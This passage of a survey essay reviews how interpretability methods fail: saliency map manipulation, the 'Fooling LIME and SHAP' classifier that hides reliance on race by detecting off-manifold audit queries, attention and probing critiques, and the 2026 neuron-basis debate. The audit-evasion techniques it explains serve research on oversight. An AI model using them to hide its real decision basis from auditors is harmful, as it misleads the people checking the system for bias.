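The first term pulls the map towards the target, the second keeps the output close to its original value, and γ sets the balance between them. The attack could give a photograph of a dog the map of a cat, or a map that spells out "this explanation was manipulated". It worked on all six methods tested, including guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, and none of the predicted classes changed. The paper's defence computes the map from a copy of the network in which a smooth curve replaces the sharp corner of each ReLU. This recovered the original map and made new attacks harder, but the map then describes the smoothed copy rather than the original network.

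Ghorbani and colleagues reject the conclusion that the manipulated maps are false. A gradient map shows how the output responds to tiny changes in one exact image. If the network responds differently to such changes in a nearly identical image, both maps are correct and the network is fragile. This is a sound defence of the gradient, but it is little help to a doctor who wants to know which part of a scan mattered.

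The same defence does not work for LIME, which claims to approximate a classifier in the neighbourhood of a real input. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, attacked it and SHAP, a similar method based on Shapley values. Both query the classifier on altered copies of a record, and those copies rarely look like real records. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to tell the two apart and built a classifier with two faces:

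e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise

In one experiment, on records of 6,172 criminal defendants, a classifier was designed to predict reoffending from race alone on real records and from an irrelevant, invented feature on artificial ones. For every defendant in the test set, the classifier gave the same answer as the racist rule, and LIME ranked the invented feature first. The attack on SHAP was less successful. It removed race from first place for 84% of defendants, and the classifier matched the racist rule for only 91%. A classifier can also behave differently on real and artificial records without anyone planning it. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proved that a model's owner can rig gradient-based explanations by retraining the model.

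### Deleting pixels and retraining

Pixel flipping also depends on how a classifier responds to unrealistic inputs. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed remove-and-retrain as a remedy. This test deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every image, trains a new network from scratch on what is left, and measures how far accuracy falls, with five training runs for each method and each amount of deletion. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation both did worse than a random ranking. In a later test on small photographs, reported in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy held for both methods until 70% of the pixels were gone. But a new network may learn from pixels that the original ignored, so a good ranking of what the original used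 can still score badly. If several pixels carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the score also favours blurry maps. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation scored equally badly, so remove-and-retrain did not show the difference between them that the randomization test had revealed.

### Objections to the randomization test

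Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that Adebayo and colleagues had blamed the methods for a property of the images. An MNIST image contains a digit and nothing else, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A random network may respond to the digit too, simply because nothing else is there. Two similar maps would then reveal nothing about the method. In causal terms the task is a confounder, because it shapes both the trained network and the images used to test it. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average the difference between the maps over several tasks t that could have produced the same image x:

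Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × P(t | x)

Here S is the map, Mₜ a network trained on task t, and M′ a random network.

They then designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of its input. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both photographs for a random network. The evidence is a set of example maps judged by eye, but the researchers knew the right answer because they had built the task around it.

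This shows that the original verdict on guided backpropagation was too broad, but it does not overturn the findings of Nie and colleagues or Sixt and colleagues. Training on the paired photographs can teach the convolutional layers to filter out baboons. Guided backpropagation reflects those layers, but not how the final layers use the information that gets through. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) similarly interprets such maps as showing the input information that takes part in a decision, not as scores for each pixel.

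Random maps can also pass the test, because a similarity score near zero counts as a pass and Adebayo and colleagues had found that they score near zero. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) describes a problem with starting at the top layer. While only the top layers are random, the layers below still compute what they learned in training, so a faithful map may keep some of its shape. The size of the change is therefore a poor way to rank methods that do respond to the weights.

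Yona and Greenfeld still accept the basic principle that a method whose output barely depends on the model cannot explain the model. But a method's output can depend heavily on the model and explain nothing about it. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random-number generator and displayed the result as a heatmap would pass the test, since any change to the weights would give a completely different map. Researchers still sometimes treat passing as stronger evidence than it is. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the cascading test to a new image classifier, found that its maps changed, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

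Researchers later used random networks to test sparse autoencoders, as the sanity checks had done for saliency maps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting such methods, still lists failing sanity checks as the characteristic fault of guided backpropagation.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, by Morcos and Leavitt, describes two experiments that measured whether people learn anything from a saliency map, which none of the tests above did. In one, the maps did not help people predict how a model would answer questions about images. In the other, they helped people only slightly in predicting a network's output for new images. Morcos and Leavitt suspect that people find the maps convincing because gradient-based methods emphasize edges, which catch the human eye whether or not they matter to the model.

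## 2018 to 2021: the same doubts about attention, probes and single neurons

Saliency maps score the input, so one natural remedy was to look directly at the numbers inside the network. Many researchers already did this by displaying attention weights, training probes (small classifiers) on activations, or labeling single neurons. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers found similar weaknesses in all three methods, using tests much like the ones saliency maps had failed.

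### Attention weights

Many text classifiers of the period used a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions and computes a vector hₜ for each word t. An attention layer then gives each word a weight αₜ. The weights add up to 1, and the model's output is

ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ)

where θ is a learned vector. Researchers often printed the text with the heavily weighted words highlighted, and readers took those words to be the reason for the output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if this were right, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should give a different output.

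Attention weights agreed only weakly with gradients. Their average rank correlation was 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation was about 0.65 on both. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not the correct answer either, so a low correlation does not show which of the two measures is wrong.

Their other tests changed the weights and kept everything else fixed. In one, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In the other, they searched for adversarial weights α̃ that were as different as possible from the originals. In essence, they solved

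maximize JSD(α̃, α), subject to a change in the output of at most 0.01

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical sets of weights and at most 0.69. The search often found weights whose JSD from the originals was close to that maximum. The model gave one scathing film review a score of 0.01 (strongly negative), with a high weight on "waste". Jain and Wallace found weights that highlighted "was" instead and left the score at 0.01. Records of diabetic patients were an exception. A few words in them reveal the diagnosis, and moving the weights off those words changed the prediction.

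The likely cause is that a BiLSTM's vector for one word already carries information about the rest of the text. Suppose that θ · hₜ is −4.6 for every word in a review. The weighted average is then also −4.6, and the output σ(−4.6) is about 0.01, whichever words the attention weights highlight.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand, separately for each text, without showing that a trained model would ever produce them. They also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false. First, they checked whether the models needed attention at all. On two news datasets, equal weights for every word worked almost as well as learned ones, so they dropped those datasets because they couldn't help settle the question. They then retrained the ordinary model from eight random starting points. For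 patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely from run to run, which made the large adversarial differences on those records less impressive.

Next they trained a whole adversarial model a to imitate the original model b on every text while using different weights:

loss = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

The first term measures the difference between the outputs, the second measures the difference between the weights, and λ sets the balance. On all four remaining datasets, they found adversaries that classified about as well as the original with an average JSD above 0.4. Finding them was harder than the text-by-text attack had suggested.

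Their last test gave each set of weights to a simple network that sees every word in isolation. The scores are F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1:

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes records | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.700 |

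The original weights clearly pick out words that are informative for the task. But on a fourth dataset, of anaemia records, the adversary's weights did just as well. A word can also be informative for the task without being one the original model relied on, so the test is better evidence for plausibility than for faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their adversaries should worry anyone who wants one faithful account of a prediction. Given both papers, an attention heatmap still needs separate evidence, and the amount of doubt depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

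This caution about attention weights has lasted. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why language models use words they have been told to avoid, calls the weights a "routing" signal rather than a direct indicator of what information the model uses. The average weight on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it avoided it.

### What a probe learns by itself

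If a probe accurately reads a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations, researchers conclude that the network represents the property. But the probe is also trained, so its accuracy may come from what it learned itself. If the activations identify a word as "the", the probe can memorize that "the" is a determiner, even if the network represents nothing about grammar.

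Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this capacity to memorize. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45 that the real task uses, and the word keeps its tag in every sentence. The random tags follow no grammar, so a probe can only learn them by heart. A good probe should do well on the real task and badly on the control:

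selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe is a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear one, but it can also learn almost any arbitrary tagging, so its accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo.

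Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, at 96.6%, but more selective, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps a probe that memorizes. They also tested the probe on a random baseline, an untrained network that reads ELMo's basic word vectors. Its accuracy there was 96.3%, which alone would have suggested that training had added almost nothing to the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

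Critics agreed that probes needed a control but objected to this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas in the control task it always has the same tag. The control is therefore unlike language, and the best model for it only memorizes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite. The random tag depends only on the word's identity, which activations usually encode, so success on the control comes partly from the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the message needed to transmit the labels and the probe together, which does not require tuning the probe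 for selectivity.

Researchers still use control tasks, and some adapt them to rule out a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activations from different points in a model's written reasoning to predict whether patching them into another run will lead to the right answer. Activations from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it.

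### From encoded to used

Even a highly selective probe does not show that the network uses the property. To test whether it does, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, deleted the property and checked whether the network got worse at its task. They studied BERT, a Google transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides of them.

The method first trains a linear probe for the property. If the probe reads it along a direction w, the next step removes that direction from every activation vector h:

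h′ = h − ((w · h)/(w · w)) w

Now w · h′ = 0, so this probe can no longer detect the property. A new probe may still find it along another direction, so Elazar and colleagues repeat the procedure until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. BERT's word-prediction layer then predicts words from what remains. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions. If that harms the predictions as much, they don't count the result as evidence that BERT uses the property.

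Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. This figure is high because the word itself was visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy afterwards | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

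The probe found the starts of phrases far more often than guessing would (59.3%), yet deleting that information from the last layer did no harm. BERT may use it earlier, since deleting it from the middle layers had some effect when the word was hidden. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion. Six is a small sample, but the result for phrase starts alone shows that a probe can find a property at a point where the network doesn't use it.

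The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks, because removing 738 of 768 directions leaves very little information of any kind, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy fell to 4.67% under both kinds of removal, which by their own rule is no evidence. Deleting a property can also remove others correlated with it. They checked for this by restoring the property and retraining the last step, and performance for grammatical relations did not fully recover. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares the original deletion method with two more precise ones. Random removal did more damage than the original method in two of three cases, but neither newer method had this problem.

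### Do selective neurons matter?

Researchers had also reported neurons that respond to cats' faces or to the sentiment of a review. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether a network depends on such neurons more than on those with no obvious meaning. They measured class selectivity, which is unrelated to the selectivity of a probe:

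class selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. If a neuron averages 9 on dogs and 1 on everything else, its class selectivity is 0.8. Morcos and colleagues set individual neurons, or whole filters in convolutional networks, to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's error grew. They chose zero because setting a filter to its average increased the error more, so the result of an ablation depends partly on what replaces the activation.

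In a network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between class selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In networks trained on small photographs it was −0.428, mostly because the more selective filters in the early layers mattered less. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective neurons might mislead researchers about how a network works. However, they tested selectivity for classes, not for simpler features such as curves.

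*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replies that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. Removing one unit can badly reduce accuracy on a few classes, and the unit's selectivity predicts that damage reasonably well. A network with 1,000 classes of equal size could lose all ability to recognize one of them, and its overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. This is a strong reply to the claim that selective neurons are unimportant, though it does not show that networks need them.

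Ablation cannot settle that, because it removes a neuron from a network that has already learned to work with it. *Selectivity considered harmful*, a study that Morcos and Leavitt summarize, instead penalized class selectivity during training. The networks largely did not need it, and some improved. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) later qualified this finding with evidence that class-selective neurons matter early in training.

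### A neuron with three meanings

The usual way to label a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues did this for neuron 221 in BERT's last layer in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They used text from three sources, and each source alone would have supported a confident but different label. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events, often beginning with a date. In those from novels, characters took things out of pockets and briefcases.

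To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sets had been chosen. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions in the same space, and 14% of the sets of sentences drawn at random. The patterns in the top sentences were therefore real, but they gave no reason to think the neurons were special.

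BERT places related sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble one another, even if the direction doesn't represent what they share. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the sentences at the far end will look different in another dataset. Similarly, the ten easternmost houses in a country may look alike because they stand in the same village, while the easternmost houses in the next country look different. Bolukbasi and colleagues supported this account by showing that a linear classifier could easily tell which dataset a sentence came from. Some patterns also came from the annotators, one of whom found almost three times as many per set as another.

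They still found some evidence that directions are meaningful, because some words became steadily more or less common along a neuron's whole range. Within one dataset, 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs showed this pattern, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four datasets, though that is still far more than chance would produce across all four. They advise testing a label on several datasets. The study covers one model and one vector per sentence, but its objection applies to any label based only on top examples.

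### Morcos and Leavitt's diagnosis

In 2020, Morcos and Leavitt argued that saliency maps and studies of single neurons had misled researchers for the same reason. Researchers had trusted their intuition without checking whether a method reflected the model or whether the examples shown were typical, and attractive pictures had made these checks seem unnecessary.

Their account of saliency maps relies on the input-shift and randomization tests. They somewhat overstate the randomization result, writing that many methods gave nearly identical maps for random networks, although the gradient and Grad-CAM maps had changed. In the workshop version, they also question the axiom that networks with identical outputs must receive identical explanations. Whether this requirement is desirable depends on the purpose, because a researcher studying a network's layers wants explanations to show internal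 differences.

On single neurons, they object to treating a picture as typical of the neuron, the neuron as responsible for a distinct part of the task, and its behaviour as typical of the network. A neuron may respond to images of random static, for example, while a program that searches for its ideal input produces a plain grey square. They also cite a study in which removing the well-known "sentiment neuron" barely affected a network's ability to detect sentiment. They asked researchers to adopt four practices:

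1. State a specific hypothesis that could turn out to be false, preferably about how a change inside the network will affect its output.
2. Be most suspicious of the most intuitive pictures ("question their 'wow'"), compare them with a baseline, and show how typical the examples are.
3. Measure the effect, because inspection by eye does not scale and invites cherry-picking.
4. If an explanation is meant to help people, run a controlled experiment to find out whether it does.

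They illustrate the first practice with a claim about neurons that respond to particular features. Calling such neurons the "foundation" of a network is too vague to test. Predicting that they exist is testable but weak, because some might arise by chance or serve no purpose. Predicting that removing them will lower accuracy is better. The strongest version compares two predictions. If the network relies on single neurons, removing those that respond to curves should reduce its accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If it relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a "curve" direction that spans many neurons should reduce accuracy more than removing the single neurons does.

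## The Distill circuits work: many lines of evidence for one claim

Also in 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a different solution to a similar problem. Their essay *Zoom In*, published in the online journal *Distill*, observed that interpretability researchers had no shared way to judge a result. Some wanted benchmarks and others user studies, but both tend to measure whether a method is useful rather than whether its claims are true. Olah and colleagues suggested borrowing the standards of natural science by treating a trained network like an organism, making empirical claims about it, and trying to prove those claims wrong.

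Claims about a whole network were too hard to test in this way, so the Distill researchers studied a few neurons at a time, along with the weights between them. Anyone who understands such a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change. This approach is rigorous, but each result covers only a tiny part of the network.

Their best-studied case was a family of ten neurons in layer 3b, an early layer of the ImageNet classifier InceptionV1. Each neuron responds to curved edges at its own preferred orientation. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) described how the neurons behave, and *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) described how the network builds them. Most researchers accepted that networks detect edges, but many doubted that they contain more meaningful features. Curves are a small step beyond edges and are easy to draw, which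 made them a good case for settling the disagreement.

### Seven arguments for a curve detector

Calling a neuron a curve detector can mean several things. *Curve Detectors* makes four claims: curves themselves make the neurons fire, rather than something that usually accompanies curves; the neurons respond to curves of many sizes and colours; they have no secondary function; and together they cover every orientation. Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments, each guarding against a different mistake.

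Feature visualization creates an image that excites a neuron as much as possible. A program starts from noise and repeatedly changes the pixels x in the direction that raises the neuron's activation a, with a step size η:

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

The images synthesized to excite these neurons always showed a curve, even when the researchers rewarded the program for producing varied images. Synthesized images guard against mistaking a correlate for the cause, since everything in them is there because it raised the neuron's activation. Many of the photographs that most excite one of the neurons, 3b:379, show clocks, so someone who saw only photographs might call it a clock detector.

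A synthesized image shows only the extreme of a neuron's response, so the researchers also examined dataset examples, real images that excite the neuron to different degrees. Cammarata labelled more than 800 of them by hand without seeing the activations, and the labels matched the activations well. But 3b:379 fires in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most of the images labelled as curves fell in the range where it fired weakly or not at all. The researchers therefore weighted each activation level a by how often it occurs, p(a):

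contribution to average output = a × p(a)

If a neuron outputs 1 on each of ninety images and 90 on another, half its total output comes from that last image. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total output of neuron 3b:379.

Photographs of curves also differ in colour, texture and lighting, so the researchers drew synthetic curves and changed one property at a time to avoid confusing these with shape. Some of the drawn curves raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, and colour made little difference. Sharp angles had a weaker effect, which grew as the researchers rounded off the corner. The experiments also exposed a weakness, since barely visible changes in orientation or curvature moved the activation by several standard deviations.

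The joint tuning test checked whether the ten neurons are copies of one curve detector at different angles or detectors for ten different objects that each have a curved side. The researchers rotated photographs that excited one neuron. As its activation fell, the next neuron's activation rose, as expected if they are copies. The ten neurons leave some gaps in the range of angles, which neurons that respond to curves in two orientations help fill.

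The other three arguments use the weights. A curve neuron receives signals from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, each through a 5 × 5 grid of weights. When a simpler detector has a similar orientation, the positive weights trace the curve, and when it has the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. The pattern rotates with the neuron's preferred orientation. Examining the weights guards against missing a second kind of input that activates the neuron but happened not to appear in the sampled images. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of one, though they could not explain many of the smaller weights.

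A neuron might track curves without the network using it, just as BERT's last layer encoded where phrases start without needing that information. To check, the researchers looked at which later neurons take input from the curve detectors. They found detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces, with weights arranged as expected.

Finally, an explanation can sound complete but be too vague to work. To test for this, one of the researchers built curve detectors by hand, setting about 50,000 weights without looking at the originals. *Curve Circuits* reports that the handmade neurons approximate the natural ones on drawn curves across a range of sizes and orientations, but work less well with colour and texture. The algorithm the researchers described can therefore produce much of the behaviour. A different algorithm might produce it too, so it also matters that this one matches the network's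 actual weights.

### How independent the arguments are

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues reasoned that if every way of looking at a neuron supports the same conclusion, they are unlikely to have missed anything big. That holds only if the methods would fail for different reasons. Testing a neuron on drawn curves and reading its weights are different enough, but some of the other arguments overlap. To read a neuron's weights, researchers must already know what the neurons in the previous layer detect, and they learn this mostly from feature visualization and dataset examples. A mistake about what those earlier neurons detect would affect all three arguments from weights.

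The check by hand-labelling was also less independent than it appears. When 3b:379 fired on images that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated, the researchers visualized the inputs that had excited it, saw faint curves, and concluded that the neuron was better than he was at spotting curves. They may have been right, since Cammarata had begun to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves. But they were treating apparent evidence against their claim as support for it. They also judged 55% to be consistent with a curve detector without saying what figure would be inconsistent with one.

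Even so, the case for the curve neurons is strong. The tests with drawn curves and the handmade circuit could both easily have failed. Olah and colleagues also used the same seven arguments for neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. They had not expected to find these neurons, so expectation alone cannot explain the discovery.

The standard took too much work to apply widely. The researchers expected their study of the curve family to take a week, but it took months. For a neuron that seemed to detect dogs' heads, Olah and colleagues described feature visualization and dataset examples as "already quite a strong argument" by themselves. Most labels were therefore supported by two kinds of evidence instead of seven.

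### What people learn from feature visualizations

Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether synthesized feature visualizations help people predict what a network does. Participants saw reference images for part of InceptionV1 and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more strongly. With synthesized reference images, they were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ordinary photographs that strongly activated the same part of the network, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, they were right 92% of the time.

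Feature visualization was also supposed to separate causes from correlates. Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by covering part of a photograph with a square. Participants had to choose which of two positions for the square would change a unit's activation more. They were right 60% of the time with no reference images, 68% with feature visualizations, and 66% to 67% with other kinds of reference images, including photographs. The visualizations helped, but they weren't clearly better than the other reference images.

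In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most recent appeared to be harder. These experiments weaken the case for labels that rest mainly on a synthesized image, but not the case for the curve detectors, which had other evidence behind them.

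### The car, the dogs and the cat

Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny metal, so Olah and colleagues wrote that the neuron was not responding to anything these have in common. They also described a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer had no such clean car detector, and the network seemed to spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly detected dogs.

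This was the original example of superposition. Olah and colleagues reasoned that cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so later layers can work out which of the two is present. Superposition makes circuits much harder to read. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them could stand for 25 different connections. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders and other methods that try to separate the features first.

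In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this evidence had been misread. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis. The car-to-dog circuit was the only example of superposition in *Zoom In*, and the only one Cammarata ever saw. As far as Cammarata knows, nobody has published another.

The original explanation also needs a later neuron that can recover the car from the activations of the dog neurons. If a car adds the pattern d to those activations and a dog produces the pattern g, the later neuron needs weights w for which w · d is large and w · g is close to zero. Cammarata reports that nothing later in the network combines the activations in this way.

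In *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article in the Chinese technology press, Gao Yunyi (2026) reports that Cammarata thinks the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the viewer, whether dogs or cars. ImageNet contains far more dogs than cars, so feature visualization tended to get stuck on images of dogs. Cammarata's team traced and ablated the circuit, and found that the signal later divides into separate car and dog pathways. They also revisited neuron 4e:55, using synthesis that stays closer to the way real images activate the network, and found that V shapes, such as a fox's face or the front of a car, excite it and round shapes suppress it.

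This reading contradicts what Olah and colleagues said about the neuron in 2020, and it needs tests as demanding as those for curves. If it is right, drawn Vs without fur or metal should excite 4e:55, and drawn circles should suppress it. The reading should also account for the cat legs. "V shape" is so broad that someone looking for one will find it in many images, so its fit to hand-picked photographs is weak evidence.

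Cammarata's other evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Researchers had found almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer easy to interpret. After Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also generally easy to interpret. In smaller networks one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in larger ones separate neurons responded to particular kinds.

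If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, giving a network fewer neurons should make unrelated features share them. Gao Yunyi reports that Cammarata reduced layer 3b from 480 neurons to ten and trained the network again. Each of the ten was still interpretable but covered a broader range of features. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for different orientations.

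These experiments are good evidence that a network of this size need not have tangled neurons. They are weaker evidence about why the original network seemed to have them, since the improved network is a different one. They are also hard to reconcile with the finding by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel that newer vision models were no easier to interpret, although the measures differ. Participants in the Zimmermann study predicted activations from images, while Cammarata asked whether neurons had clear explanations and used better visualization tools.

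To explain the mixtures that remain, Cammarata proposes recursive generalization, in which a neuron's meaning grows by small, sensible steps during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". But a person can connect almost any two things by a chain of small steps. The idea would be easier to test if researchers predicted a neuron's next step before continuing training, or checked how often people find equally convincing chains between meanings paired at random.

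### The dispute over language models

Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. About 90% of the poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, Cammarata's own project at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of an older model's neurons interpretable. Both the tools and the models changed between the two studies, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the difference. Cammarata also acknowledges that the figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing.

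Another group, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), had already found reasons to return to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* showed that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with its neurons as with the features from a sparse autoencoder.

Cammarata then co-authored the technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. In every layer, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%.

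This shows that weak activations matter little to the average prediction, so researchers may be able to ignore many of the confusing inputs that excite a neuron only slightly. It does not show that a neuron has one meaning, because a neuron could fire rarely but for unrelated reasons. Tigges and colleagues examined that question separately by tracing what excites each neuron and what its output affects. They found that most neurons had a single role, or one far more important than the others, but they accept that some are polysemantic. They also tested whether written descriptions of neurons could predict their activations.

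The sparsity result came from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, fixing the rise in loss at 2.9% and finding how many neurons each model had to keep. In all four families of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed for each token still rose:

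| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Both sides can cite these results. The falling share supports the claim that neurons are sparse. The rising count matters more to someone who wants to understand a prediction in full, since 286,000 neurons are too many for a person to examine one by one.

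inneratom-ai also found that the original figure depends on what is counted. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted similar tokens together. Sorting the tokens with a standard clustering program made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet tried this on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

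In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, studied polysemanticity by looking at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John" to the output, for John the Ripper and the apostle John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

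A neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation, so one that mixed unrelated concepts should often add them together. The low rate is therefore evidence against arbitrary mixing. But the example also shows that the number of meanings a neuron has depends on how we define them. This neuron has one meaning if we count the word "John", but at least two if we count the people it refers to.

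Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so no single neuron holds the fact, although the neurons involved generally represented related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

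Several groups have now found that neurons in language models are more useful for interpretation than most researchers had assumed, but why is much less settled. Recursive generalization is still a working hypothesis of Cammarata and colleagues at Goodfire, as is their claim that superposition was never needed to explain InceptionV1. The curve detectors are not in dispute, because both explanations are consistent with those neurons detecting curves.

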